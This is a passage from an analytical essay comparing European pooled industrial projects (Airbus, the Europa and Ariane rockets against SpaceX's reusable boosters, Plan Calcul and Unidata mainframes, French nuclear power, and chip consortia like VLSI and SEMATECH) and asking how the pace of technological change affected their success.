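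Mann had warned of this in her comments on Baldwin and Krugman, arguing that a change in airlines' routes could make an aircraft's commercial life much shorter than its maker had planned. While the A380 was in development, aviation technology changed slowly, but demand shifted. A maker that misjudges demand may fail because, as Baldwin and Krugman observe, aircraft companies practically stake their survival on each new generation.

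### Customers, management and time

Chalmers, in Works in Progress, considers attention to customers the biggest reason for Airbus's success. Béteille spent time with Air France, Lufthansa and several American airlines, and when European carriers lowered their traffic forecasts he reduced the A300 from 300 seats to about 250. The smaller aircraft could use existing engines, which saved the cost of a new Rolls-Royce design, but Britain then withdrew from the project. Airbus calculated that the A300 cost airlines 20 per cent less per trip to operate than the competing three-engined American jets. The failures of Concorde and the VFW-Fokker 614 support Chalmers's explanation, because few airlines wanted either aircraft. The A380 weakens it, because Airbus consulted its customers for years and still built the wrong aircraft.

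Chalmers also credits strong central leadership. Airbus, unlike Unidata, had a single sales organisation, and one team led the design. But its finances were much less unified. In the late 1980s an outside report warned that Airbus might not survive without radical reform. Airbus then appointed its first finance director and cut its supervisory board from 17 members to five, according to the Los Angeles Times' *4-Nation Concern Restructures Management*. Central control of design and sales probably helped, but the financial arrangements were weak enough to have endangered a company without government support.

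Burigana puts the American manufacturers' failure to respond first among the reasons for Airbus's breakthrough. The A300 was larger and cheaper to run than American narrow-bodied jets, and smaller than the American wide-bodied ones. Gernot Klepper, an economist at the Kiel Institute, calls this gap a "window" that had opened in the 1970s. Boeing did not deliver its first 767 until 1982, eight years after the A300 entered service. Attention to customers helped Airbus find the gap, and its competitors' slow response kept the gap open long enough for the company to survive its worst years. If rivals had replaced their products every two years, a better aircraft would have arrived in 1976, during Airbus's sales drought.

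The partners' lag was also well below its upper limit of seven years. They made their last major change to the A300's size in 1970, when Air France asked for more seats, and the aircraft entered service less than four years later, in May 1974. According to Baldwin and Krugman, a successful airliner stays on the market for about twenty years, so the lag took up less than a fifth of a generation.

Long product generations did not guarantee a profit, even for companies that sold many aircraft. By the end of 1984, Lockheed had delivered 248 L-1011s and Airbus had delivered 252 A300s, and both companies had lost money. Lockheed had lost billions and abandoned civil aviation. Its L-1011 competed directly with the DC-10, while the A300 at first had no direct competitor. Airbus also had governments willing to finance the A320 before the A300 had paid for itself.

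## Launchers: one sector before and after its product cycle shortened

Launchers, the rockets that carry satellites into orbit, show the effect of speed more clearly than a comparison of Airbus with Unidata does. European governments have developed them jointly since the 1960s, mostly through the European Space Agency (ESA) since 1975, with much the same national industries throughout. The technology changed slowly for most of that period. In the 2010s the American company SpaceX began to land and reuse the largest part of its rockets, while Europe was developing a rocket that could fly only once.

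### Europa and Ariane

Europe's first joint launcher, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit. Britain supplied the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Airbus's *Aiming for the Stars with Europe's Launch Vehicles* attributes the failure to technical and organisational shortcomings, and notes that no single authority controlled the project.

In 1972 France proposed a replacement, Ariane, and guaranteed more than half of the money. It also offered a precise technical definition of the rocket and asked for centralised management. The French manufacturer Aerospatiale became the industrial architect, responsible for the whole design, and German, Spanish and other French companies worked as contractors. Ariane 1 flew in 1979. A year later the partners set up a company, Arianespace, to sell launches. Its Ariane 4 made 113 successful flights between 1988 and 2003 and took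 half of the commercial market for satellite launches, where customers could have bought American rockets instead.

Speed cannot explain why Ariane succeeded where Europa had failed, because both were expensive projects in the same slow field, only a few years apart. Airbus credits central control, but it has a stake in that explanation because Aerospatiale later became part of it. France had also gained experience from its national rocket, Diamant, which put 11 payloads into orbit in 12 launches. Governments also had a stronger motive by then. Without Europa, France and West Germany needed American rockets to launch Symphonie, their pair of communications satellites, and the US State Department agreed only if they did not use the satellites commercially.

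The slow pace left time for long preparation. ESA began full-scale studies of Ariane 5 in January 1985 and approved its development almost three years later. Arianespace could keep selling Ariane 4 in the meantime, and the new rocket still had an advantage when it arrived, taking about 50,000 hours to manufacture compared with 100,000 for Ariane 4. According to the Belfer Center's *Europe's Falcon Moment*, the United States still launched no more than twice as often as Europe in the mid-2010s.

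### How SpaceX shortened the cycle

A rocket's first stage, or booster, lifts it through the thickest part of the atmosphere and drops away after a few minutes. An expendable rocket's booster then falls into the sea. SpaceX's Falcon 9 booster keeps some fuel in reserve, restarts its engines to slow its fall and lands upright on a ship or a concrete pad. SpaceX then refurbishes it and flies it again.

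SpaceX announced Falcon 9 in October 2005 and first flew it in 2010, about three years later than planned, according to Primal Nebula. It introduced improved versions in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Between those dates it practised landings with boosters that had already done their job on a paid launch, so a failed landing cost it little. It first recovered a booster in December 2015 and first reflew one in March 2017.

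Public money helped SpaceX. In 2006 NASA agreed to pay the company $278 million as it reached set milestones, including three demonstration flights. NASA's later cargo and crew programmes also paid fixed prices for proven results, according to the Belfer Center. NASA bought a service and did not ask for a reusable rocket, so SpaceX could add reuse without reopening an agreement between governments.

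SpaceX's launches then rose from 25 in 2020, according to Space Daily's *On 18 August, SpaceX logged its 100th launch of 2026* (2026), to 165 in 2025. Reused boosters flew 157 of those 165 missions, and one had been reused 34 times, the Miami Herald reports from the company's share prospectus.

SpaceX has passed on only part of its savings to customers. *SpaceX forecasts plummeting launch costs* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had cut the cost of reaching orbit from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $2,700. But it raised Falcon 9's list price from $70 million in 2025 to $74 million in 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX's Tuesday twilight Falcon 9 rocket launch sends 29 Starlink satellites*. SpaceX has little reason to pass on lower costs while its rivals cannot undercut it, and it could cut its price if a serious competitor appeared.

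Falcon 9 was also cheap to develop, at roughly $400 million according to Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*, although that figure probably omits much of the later work on reuse. Its successor, the fully reusable Starship, has already cost more than $15 billion. The cost of entering the launcher sector therefore fell for one generation and may rise steeply for the next.

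### Ariane 6 and the lag

ESA's members agreed in December 2014 to build Ariane 6 as an expendable rocket, at a development cost of roughly €4 billion. They wanted launches to cost about half as much as Ariane 5's. They planned a first flight in 2020, but Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024.

Engineers settled many details after 2014, but the agreement had in effect ruled out reuse. Ariane 6 depends on solid-fuel boosters, which burn until they are empty and cannot restart to land. Replacing them would have required a different rocket, factory and division of work between countries. The lag for reuse was 9.6 years, against about five and a half in the original plan. The table divides both figures by two possible lengths of a product generation.

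| Length of a generation | Planned lag (5.5 years) | Actual lag (9.6 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years, the time Ariane 4 stayed in service | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2.65 years, the average interval between Falcon 9 versions from 2010 to 2018 | 2.1 | 3.6 |

At the older pace, even the delayed Ariane 6 would have arrived well within one generation. The figure of 3.6 generations overstates how far behind it was, because it counts every new version of Falcon 9 as a generation. If only reuse counts, since it was the one change that made launches clearly cheaper, Ariane 6 arrived one generation late. SpaceX has kept Block 5, the 2018 version of Falcon 9, in service ever since. By March 2026 it had flown 554 successful missions and failed once, according to Contrary Research.

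SpaceX first reflew a booster 2.3 years after the European agreement, so Ariane 6 would have been outdated even if it had flown on time in 2020. If governments had waited for SpaceX's reflight and then kept to their original schedule of five and a half years, a reusable Ariane could have flown in late 2022. Reuse would probably have taken longer to develop, but even with two extra years, the rocket would have flown at about the same time as Ariane 6 actually did.

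ESA began studying reusable launchers in 1988 and judged in the 1990s that the technology would not be ready before 2005. It started a programme in 1999 to develop the necessary technology, then suspended it because member states disagreed over how to distribute the resources. This indecision did Europe little harm while no competitor had a reusable booster.

By late 2026 Europe was launching far less often than the United States. Ariane 6 made its tenth flight on 24 November, its fifth of the year, and Parsonson (2026), in *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*, expected one more before the year ended. SpaceX had made its 125th launch of 2026 by early November, according to the Russian site iXBT's *SpaceX провела 125-й запуск в 2026 году, компания впервые готовится поймать Starship* (2026). In 2025 the United States made 179 successful launches and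 Europe made seven.

Ariane 6 has a large private customer in Amazon, which booked 18 launches in 2022 for its satellite internet network and ordered six more in September 2026, according to Mediasat's *Ariane 6 Launches 36 More Amazon Leo Internet Satellites* (2026). Four of the rocket's first five flights in 2026 carried Amazon's satellites. Amazon was free to buy elsewhere, so its orders count as commercial success, but they also reflect a shortage of alternatives. Its network competes with SpaceX's Starlink, Amazon has to finish deploying it by July 2029, and an explosion in May had grounded New Glenn, one of the American rockets it was relying on.

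Ariane 6 has not yet outlasted its subsidy. In 2023 ESA's members agreed to support its operation with up to €340 million a year, and the Belfer Center describes it as "not price competitive".

### The defence of an expendable rocket

Defenders of the 2014 decision argue that Europe launches too rarely to recover the cost of developing reuse. Lionnet and Cuellar of Eurospace, the trade association of European space manufacturers, estimated in 2021 that a reusable rocket pays only if it flies at least six to nine times a year. An example with invented costs shows why volume matters so much. Suppose an expendable rocket costs €100 million to build, of which the booster accounts for €60 million, and that refurbishing a booster costs €6 million. If each booster flies ten times, a launch costs:

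€40 million for the other parts + €6 million for a tenth of a booster + €6 million for refurbishment = €52 million.

A reusable rocket also carries less, because its booster has to save fuel for the landing. Falcon 9 can lift nearly 23 tonnes to a low orbit if SpaceX discards the booster and about 18 if the booster lands. Launching a full expendable load on reusable rockets would therefore cost 52 × 23/18, or about €66 million, a saving of €34 million. If developing reuse cost €2 billion, a company that sold the equivalent of five such loads a year would need about twelve years to recover it, while one that sold fifty would need just over one.

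Low volume would also leave the factory with few boosters to build. If Europe launched ten times a year and each booster flew ten times, it would build one new booster a year and gain little from the learning curve.

The price comparison also depends on the satellite's destination. Many communications satellites go to geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they stay above the same point on the equator. SpaceX's $74 million list price covers up to 5.5 tonnes to the transfer orbit on the way there. The larger version of Ariane 6 can carry 11 tonnes, or two 5.5-tonne satellites, so it could match or beat SpaceX's price per satellite if a launch cost $148 million or less. Arianespace would need two customers whose satellites were ready at the same time, but it sold many shared launches on Ariane 4.

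The last argument is assured access, the ability to launch without a foreign supplier's permission. Symphonie showed the risk of depending on one. Recent failures suggest that even a country with several rockets can run short of launch capacity. Vulcan, another American rocket that Amazon relies on, lost 40 of the company's satellites on 15 November 2026.

Critics can reply that Europe's launch volume was low partly because its launches were expensive. SpaceX created much of its own demand. It began launching Starlink in 2019, two years after it first reused a booster, and used 122 of its 165 launches in 2025 for Starlink, according to Stacker. The other 43 were still about six times Europe's total. But in 2014 nobody could be sure that a satellite network on that scale would attract enough subscribers. The argument about volume was stronger when governments made the decision than it is now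 that Ariane 6 is approaching six flights a year with a backlog of orders from Amazon.

The delay also weakens the argument from assured access. Europe lost the use of Russia's Soyuz rocket in 2022 and retired Ariane 5 in 2023, a year before its replacement flew. Some strategic European satellites had to fly on Falcon 9, according to Key4biz's *Spazio, per l'accesso autonomo l'ESA punta sui razzi riutilizzabili*. A more ambitious reusable design might have taken longer, so the episode is better evidence against retiring Ariane 5 early than for choosing a reusable design in 2014.

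### Buying from competing firms

After that gap, ESA's members changed how they support launchers. At a summit in Seville in 2023, they started the European Launcher Challenge, in which private companies develop their own small rockets. Key4biz reports that ESA also intends to choose among industry proposals for its next heavy launcher instead of leading the development itself.

On 27 August 2026 ESA announced the first European Launcher Challenge contracts, worth €197.8 million for Isar Aerospace, €186.9 million for Rocket Factory Augsburg and €158.9 million for PLD Space. ESA pays the companies as they reach milestones, and they must achieve an orbital launch before 2028, according to its *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026). According to Dagens PS's *543 miljoner euro till tre raketbolag*, they must then demonstrate a more capable rocket, with private investors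 paying at least 40 per cent of the upgrade.

Isar reached orbit nine days after the announcement (ESA, *Isar Aerospace achieves first launch to orbit from continental Europe*, 2026). PLD Space plans its first orbital test for the first half of 2027 (CNA, *PLD Space signs first commercial launch deal with Mitsubishi Electric*). These rockets are far smaller than Ariane 6. Isar's Spectrum is designed to carry up to one tonne to low orbit, compared with about 22 tonnes for the larger version of Ariane 6.

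The reform is only partly a move to buying services. Of the four companies that had reached the contract stage, only MaiaSpace, the one French company, asked for launch orders instead of development support. According to *ESA Explains Delay in Signing MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract* (Parsonson, 2026), that choice complicated the negotiations, and ESA had still not signed the company's contract in November. National interests also remain strong. Countries choose which contracts to fund, so Germany pays most of the cost of the two German rockets and Spain pays most of the cost of the Spanish one.

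ESA has gone further with cargo, awarding The Exploration Company up to €760 million in September 2026 after an open competition. The contract includes €310 million for a demonstration flight to the International Space Station, 40 per cent of it from private investors, and an optional €450 million for two more missions, according to The Brussels Times' *€760m ESA contract marks bold push for European autonomy in space*.

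Launchers are some of the best evidence for the claim about speed, because similar institutions that had won half of a commercial market fell far behind after one change in technology. But SpaceX's launch volume rose at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show that a slow decision caused the whole decline. Competition doesn't guarantee a short lag either. Isar took eight years from its founding to reach orbit, only about a year and a half less than Ariane 6 took from the 2014 agreement. The main difference is that ESA now supports several designs, can stop paying a company that misses its milestones, and leaves each company free to change its rocket.

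Long programmes with a single design still exist. ESA is proposing to spend €9 billion on a system to launch European astronauts by 2036. It might need another Ariane 6 launch pad (Parsonson, 2026, *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad*). If ESA's members fixed the system's design at the start, its lag would be about as long as Ariane 6's.

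## Computers: speed, unclear targets and weak firms in Plan Calcul and Unidata

Mainframe computers were expensive to develop and changed faster than aircraft, so if the claim about speed is right, state-led pooling should have failed there. It did, first with Plan Calcul, a French programme that began in 1966, and then with Unidata, which joined the company at the centre of Plan Calcul to Siemens and Philips. But both ventures also had weak or quarrelling firms and an uncertain market, which might have made them fail in a slower field too. France's nuclear power programme helps to separate these causes, because the same French elite ran it in the same centralised way and it succeeded.

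### Plan Calcul

Two events persuaded President Charles de Gaulle's government that France needed its own computer industry. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought a majority of Bull, the largest French computer maker, which then dropped two of its own machines. The United States also refused export licences for powerful computers that France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted for its work on the hydrogen bomb.

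The government arranged mergers that produced a single national company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), in December 1966. CII first built computers under licence from an American firm, Scientific Data Systems, then brought out its own mainframes, the Iris 50 in 1970 and the Iris 80 in 1971. Government departments favoured CII's mainframes when buying computers, while French makers of software and small computers had to compete on the open market. CII's Mitra 15 minicomputer sold well in that open market through the following decade.

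*Plan Calcul* (2022), a study of the programme's archives, found that the government wanted to avoid an "arsenal" system, in which the state finances, directs and buys a product much as it would a weapon. The government nevertheless became CII's source of money, its entrepreneur and its customer. CII's sales to ministries are therefore weak evidence of whether buyers with a free choice wanted its machines.

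Garcia Calvo and Hancké put the subsidy at 300 million francs a year between 1967 and 1975 (about €316 million in 2020 prices). Over nine years that makes 2.7 billion francs, or roughly $500 million at the exchange rates of the period. Figures from the time were lower, at a little over $100 million for the first five years and a larger sum planned for the next five. The total was therefore probably between $200 million and $500 million. At the upper end, France alone would have spent nearly as much on computers as three governments had expected to spend on the A300.

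In 1976 the government merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, the American-controlled successor to the old Bull. Subsidies then rose to 2 billion francs a year for several years, which Garcia Calvo and Hancké convert to €2.1 billion today. The real increase was probably smaller, because they use the same conversion rate as for the earlier period even though French prices rose steeply in the 1970s. The state gave up the policy in the early 1980s. The policy's most durable result was a research institute founded in 1967, now called Inria.

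### Unidata

By 1971 IBM held more than half of the market in almost every European country. Maurice Allègre, who headed the French programme, warned that Europe would lose its computer industry unless its countries cooperated. In 1969 Eurodata, a consortium of CII, Britain's ICL, West Germany's Telefunken and Italy's Olivetti, had already tried and failed to displace IBM at the European Space Research Organisation, as The Irish Times' *Seeing beyond Europe* recounts.

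CII began talks with Siemens and Philips in 1971, and the three companies founded Unidata in 1973. According to *The European Enterprise as a “Fortress”* (Hilger, 2008), the press called it "Europe's answer to the American challenge", and the French and German governments promoted it as a defensive move. The partners planned a common range of computers to compete with IBM's. Philips did part of its work at MBLE, a Belgian subsidiary. In *Témoignage de Ferdinand de Wasseige* (2026), de Wasseige recalls asking to move from telecommunications to computers there because he hoped for work more in tune with the times.

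Unidata delivered its first computers in 1974. That year, France elected Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former finance minister who strongly opposed Plan Calcul. CGE, a French electrical group with a stake in CII, also objected to a European computer industry controlled by its rival Siemens. France withdrew from Unidata in 1975 and chose to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull instead.

Herb Grosch, an American computer scientist who wrote a column for the German trade paper Computerwoche, also saw Siemens's dominance as a cause. His *Checkup Time III* lists it alongside the world economic slump and the weakening of Gaullism, and describes the common range as only "somewhat compatible". Grosch had doubted CII before Unidata existed. In 1971 he predicted that the company would disappear by 1975, which was wrong by about a year.

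Unidata ended after two years with machines already on sale, so customers had hardly any time to judge them. Airbus had not delivered any aircraft two years after it was founded. Nobody can know how Unidata's machines would have sold if its owners had been as patient as Airbus's.

### The nuclear comparison

In 1974 France began rapidly building more nuclear power stations under the Messmer Plan, to reduce its dependence on foreign energy. The government never put the plan to a parliamentary debate. It gave the work to Electricité de France (EDF), the state electricity monopoly. A small group of engineers there had great independence and money to cover problems as they arose. EDF sent some of its engineers to found supplier companies. It also had a leading role in the committees that wrote technical standards, so its own suppliers were often the only firms able to meet them.

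EDF concentrated on a single type of reactor, so research money went to one design and suppliers could count on repeat orders, which helped them learn quickly. The programme cost an estimated 400 billion francs. EDF provided half of this, commercial loans covered 42 per cent, and the state contributed 8 per cent directly. State ownership of the main banks and government guarantees on EDF's debt kept the loans cheap. EDF and its suppliers later expanded abroad.

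Plan Calcul shared people as well as methods with the nuclear programme, and its first head, Robert Galley, came from the Atomic Energy Commission. Garcia Calvo and Hancké argue that the French approach suited reactors because planners could identify one end point and concentrate everything on it, whereas in computers nobody could say in advance which design would win. They cite the mainframe, IBM's personal computer and Apple's as competing paths. Apple's reached the market in 1976 and IBM's in 1981, so these machines help to explain why Bull struggled later but cannot have caused Unidata's break-up in 1975. For CII's planners, the practical alternative to a mainframe was a minicomputer like the Mitra 15.

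Both programmes started from American designs, which makes the role of speed easier to see. France abandoned its own gas-cooled reactor design in 1969 after years of work, and EDF then standardised on a pressurised-water reactor built under licence from Westinghouse. That reactor stayed competitive long enough for French firms to build dozens of similar units, while CII's licensed computers needed replacing within a few years. A clear target is much more useful if it doesn't keep changing, which is more likely in a field where technology moves slowly.

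However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of a clear target, because the customers also differed. EDF bought the reactors for its own use, and French households could not choose another electricity company. CII could rely on ministries to buy its computers, but it also had to persuade banks and manufacturers that were free to buy from IBM. The single reactor design might have looked much riskier if EDF had needed to sell reactors to hundreds of private buyers.

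### Weak firms and unsuitable institutions

Garcia Calvo and Hancké generalise from cases like these to two conditions for successful industrial policy. The first is that firms have what management scholars call dynamic capabilities, meaning they can spot new opportunities and rearrange their staff, money and equipment to use them. The second is that the policy's aims fit the national institutions that supply research, skills and finance. They argue that a policy can succeed if one condition exists and the state supplies the other, but will almost certainly fail if both are missing. The table sets out their cases.

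| | Capable firms | Weak firms |
|---|---|---|
| **Institutions fit** | German cars, 1980s–2000s: only light support needed | French nuclear power, 1970s–1980s: the state built up the firms |
| **Institutions do not fit** | European electronics, 1980s–2000s: public bodies built the missing institutions | British cars, 1970s–1980s, and Plan Calcul: failure |

Garcia Calvo and Hancké argue that centralised French planning clashed with an industry that needed decentralised experiments, and that CII was too weak to turn the aid into good products. The political scientist John Zysman had earlier blamed hierarchy and low trust inside French companies for blocking the informal exchanges that computer development required. Garcia Calvo and Hancké think this explanation is incomplete, because French carmakers had similar habits and still restructured in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

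The theory explains Plan Calcul better than Unidata. CII was small, but Siemens was a large industrial group and Philips was Europe's leading electronics company. Less than ten years after Unidata ended, Philips helped to found the chip-equipment maker ASML, one of the theory's success stories. If Philips and Siemens count as capable firms, CII's failure to recover after joining them still needs explaining. If their computer divisions count as weak, the theory holds, but it then depends on judging each division's ability before the result is known.

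### What the structure of the technology predicts

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt proposed in 1991 that an industry performs best when its governance suits its technology. He described technologies by their coupling and complexity. Coupling is how closely the steps of development and production are linked. In an aircraft, for example, a heavier engine may require changes to the wing, so one organisation has to keep the parts consistent. In a loosely coupled technology, engineers can improve one component without disturbing the others. Complexity is the amount of feedback between steps. If late results keep changing what the earlier steps should do, a central office soon has more information than it can handle, and local teams have to solve problems by trial and error.

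Kim and Hart (2001), in *Technological Capacity as Fitness*, turned Kitschelt's five classes of technology into six and considered the structure of companies as well as the role of the state. Three of the six classes cover most of the sectors discussed here.

| Examples | Coupling | Complexity | Governance that should fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace, nuclear power, large computer systems | Tight | High | Large integrated companies, with the state carrying much of the risk |
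| Memory chips, consumer electronics | Fairly tight | Moderately low | Cooperating firms with some state help |
| Software, microprocessors, biotechnology | Loose | High | Many specialised firms, with the state as regulator and research funder |

Tight coupling calls for central control, but high complexity overloads it. Kitschelt thought technologies with both traits were hard to organize efficiently, so they developed only "under the tutelage of national governments" that took over most of the investors' risk. On this view, France was right to treat a mainframe like an airliner, but software needed a quite different approach.

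Unidata is a poor test of that prediction. It had government backing, but its three owners never formed the integrated company that Kitschelt recommends. His theory would therefore predict its failure, even though large computers belong to the class that favours the state.

Plan Calcul followed the recommended form much more closely, with one national company and a state that provided the finance, much of the direction and many of the orders. It still failed, which counts against the prediction. This may be partly because no single class describes a computer well. A mainframe's hardware was tightly coupled, but its usefulness also depended on software, which Kim and Hart place in the loosely coupled class. CII's structure could have suited the hardware and still been a bad way to write software.

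Kim and Hart also describe how the industry later split into specialised layers, with Microsoft supplying the operating system for personal computers and Intel the microprocessor. This split made an integrated national computer maker less suitable. Because it came largely after Unidata's collapse, it can explain some of Bull's later trouble but not the quarrel of 1975.

The theory also has difficulty with aircraft. It attributes fast, unpredictable change to complexity, and so places aerospace among the technologies that advance by leaps. But airliner generations last for decades, and Seabright thought the target for an aircraft was unusually clear. The theory puts reactors, airliners and mainframes in the same class, yet state-led projects succeeded with the first two and failed with mainframes, so something other than coupling and complexity must explain the difference. Possible explanations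 include the speed of technological change and the freedom of computer buyers to choose IBM.

### Four explanations that leave out speed

The most direct explanation of Unidata's failure is duplicated engineering, which Chalmers blames in Works in Progress. If each partner writes its own operating system, the venture loses much of the saving that justified it. Customers also gain little, because a program written for one partner's machine may not run on another's.

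The four factors that Nouveau identified for the think tank CERRE also do not include speed. They are the partners' alternatives, their mix of skills, government demand and fair return, and all four seem to have worked against Unidata.

France had an attractive alternative to Unidata in Honeywell-Bull and took it. An American partner had become available again, and a merger allowed the government to keep a French-controlled computer company. In launchers, by contrast, American restrictions gave France good reason to persist with Ariane.

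Siemens, Philips and CII were also too alike, because all three made computers and wanted to keep making them. Dividing the range therefore required someone to give up a product. Governments could influence demand only from the ministries and public companies they controlled, while IBM had the larger private market. CGE was hostile to Siemens over fair return, fearing that the German partner would gain most from French public money.

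It is impossible to tell from Unidata which factor mattered most, because all of them made failure more likely. Their effects are also hard to separate from the politics of the time. If Giscard d'Estaing had lost the 1974 election, France might have stayed in Unidata despite the appeal of Honeywell-Bull and CGE's complaints. A different president would have had less effect on CII's weakness or the partners' incompatible machines.

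### How much speed explains

IBM announced its System/360 mainframes in 1964 and their successor, the System/370, in 1970, which suggests that a product generation lasted about six years. That is much shorter than an airliner generation and about three times as long as a chipmaking one. The table compares the longest plausible lag for each European product with the length of a generation.

| Product | Earliest likely design freeze | Delivery | Lag | Generation | Lag ÷ generation |
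|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A300 | 1970 | 1974 | 4 years | 20 years | 0.2 |
| Iris 50 | 1966 | 1970 | 4 years | 6 years | 0.7 |
| Unidata's first computers | 1971 | 1974 | 3 years | 6 years | 0.5 |

The Iris 50 took no longer than the A300, but its lag was more than three times as large a share of a generation. CII had designed it to compete with one IBM range but had to sell it against the next, because it appeared in the year IBM announced the System/370. Faster turnover therefore probably caused some of the damage to Plan Calcul. IBM's customers could also keep running their old programs on the new machines, which gave them another reason to stay with IBM.

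Unidata's machines were at most half a generation behind, unless the partners carried over older designs. A company can survive that handicap, and Unidata broke up before IBM replaced the System/370. The speed of technological change therefore explains little of the breakup. The owners' rival interests and the change of government in Paris explain it much better, and both could have broken up an aircraft consortium.

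The speed of technological change mattered most later, when the industry turned to personal computers while Bull still specialised in mainframes. The state covered Bull's losses for years and did not privatise it until the 1990s. Seabright's argument that politicians are slow to close failures applies strongly here, because the subsidies supported a product that fewer customers wanted each year.

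But other computer makers struggled too. Tech Monitor's review of Paul Gannon's history of the industry, *Trojan Horses and National Champions*, describes ICL as barely profitable and in Fujitsu's hands by 1995, Philips as out of computers and Olivetti as in decline. IBM lost billions of dollars in the early 1990s. Fast change hurt established mainframe makers with very different owners, so Bull's decline is only limited evidence about state-led projects.

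European governments did try a form of pooling that avoided betting on one machine. Sandholtz (1992), in *High-Tech Europe*, notes that attempts at technological collaboration had "repeatedly foundered" for twenty years before the European Community started ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology. Twelve large companies helped plan it, and a pilot phase in 1983 funded 38 of over 200 proposals. The main programme began in 1984 with a five-year budget of 1.5 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency), half of it from the participants, and used it up in three years.

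ESPRIT funded many projects and did not try to design a common computer, so planners did not need to know which product would succeed. Garcia Calvo and Hancké judge its measurable results limited, although it helped European firms keep working together. Governments also kept supporting national champions, according to The Irish Times, and those companies still declined. More flexible research did not by itself give them computers that customers preferred to IBM's.

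## Semiconductors: pooling in a field that is both fast and expensive

Chipmaking is the closest historical match to frontier AI's mix of speed and cost. Chipmakers introduced a new manufacturing process about every three years until the mid-1990s and about every two years after, and each process needs expensive machines and factories. Pooling can work in such a field, despite Unidata's collapse. Companies used the results of two large pooled projects, Japan's VLSI project and America's SEMATECH, and European research programmes helped the Dutch company ASML become the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Members of these projects shared manufacturing research, but each company designed its own products and built its own factories, and none of the projects sold chips.

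| Project | Members | Years | Budget | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI project | Five Japanese companies | 1976–1980 | $288 million in total | 43%, as interest-free loans |
| Fifth Generation | Nine Japanese companies | 1982–1992 | About $40 million a year planned | Nearly all |
| SEMATECH | 14 American companies at its peak | Federal funding 1987–1996 | About $200 million a year | Just under half |
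| JESSI | Philips, Siemens, SGS-Thomson and many others | 1989–1996 | Nearly 4 billion ECU planned | About half |
| IMEC | A Belgian laboratory open to companies worldwide | Since 1984 | $280 million in 2005 | About 30% in 2000–2001 |
| EUCLIDES | ASML, Carl Zeiss, Oxford Instruments | 1998–2000 | $8.68 million from the European Commission, plus the companies' money | Part |

### Japan's VLSI project

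Chipmakers print circuits on silicon wafers by lithography, normally by projecting light through a patterned mask. Finer lines fit more components on each chip. In 1975 Japanese politicians heard that IBM would soon launch computers built with much denser chips, known as very large-scale integration (VLSI) chips. Sakakibara (1983) interviewed participants and read the project's records for *From Imitation to Innovation*, and found that the ruling Liberal Democratic Party pushed for a joint laboratory. The industry ministry doubted that it would work, and the companies feared for their independence but wanted the subsidy.

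Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba lent about 100 researchers to the laboratory. They spent half a year arguing over its location and about a year choosing topics. They settled on "common and basic" technology, such as lithography and the quality of silicon crystals, and left applied work to two smaller groups of companies. Each company kept its own products and continued to assess the staff it had lent, which reassured researchers that they could return to their careers.

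By 1980 the project had built machines that used electron beams to draw lines one micrometre wide or less. It had also produced more than 1,000 patent applications, 16 per cent of them for inventions by people from different companies. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80 per cent to about 50 per cent. The fall is better evidence of the project's effect than the laboratory manager's own view that Japan had caught up with IBM, but Japanese equipment makers might have gained some of that share without the project.

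Sakakibara credits the project's success partly to a clear, shared goal of matching IBM by 1980. IBM had cancelled its Future System project in 1975, but the companies still needed denser chips. The timing also suited a large joint laboratory, because scientists had already proposed many ways to make such chips and the remaining work was to test them systematically.

### The Fifth Generation project

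Japan modelled its next large computer project on VLSI but gave it the much vaguer goal of building machines that could reason like people. Sakakibara lists nine member companies, including all five from VLSI, and a planned laboratory of 40 scientists working for at least ten years. The researchers committed early to logic programming, in which a programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer derives the answers. They built special parallel computers to run these programs.

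By the time the main project ended in 1992, ordinary computers with mass-produced microprocessors had become so fast and cheap that customers had little reason to buy specialized ones. The industry ministry gave away the project's software. The project had lasted ten years, more than three chip generations at the pace of the time, while the VLSI project had lasted little more than one generation.

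The Fifth Generation project's vague target probably did as much harm as its length. VLSI researchers could measure the width of a line, but nobody could specify how well a reasoning machine had to perform, or which kind of computer would reason best. The Fifth Generation planners also chose the type of computer to build, whereas the VLSI members had kept product decisions for themselves. The damage was limited because the companies kept selling conventional computers and the project's planned annual budget was only a little over half of VLSI's $72 million.

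### SEMATECH and its members' research spending

American chipmakers lost market share to Japanese rivals in the early 1980s, and the VLSI project partly inspired their response. Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments, Motorola and other companies formed SEMATECH in 1987. The Defense Department paid almost half the cost because its advisers considered the industry's decline a threat to national security.

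According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), each SEMATECH member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. Members also supplied about 220 of the 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas. SEMATECH did not design chips, and its rules forbade it to sell them. Members could spend as much as they liked on their own research.

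SEMATECH's managers at first mainly tested equipment on its own production line, but within a few years they began paying American equipment makers to develop better machines. Spending on such projects rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. LSI Logic, Micron and Harris objected to the change and left.

Irwin and Klenow considered two ways SEMATECH might affect its members' research spending. Total spending should rise if SEMATECH committed members to research that also helped their rivals, and fall if it let them share results instead of duplicating each other's work. In their view, only the need for commitment would justify a subsidy, since companies already have a private reason to share costs.

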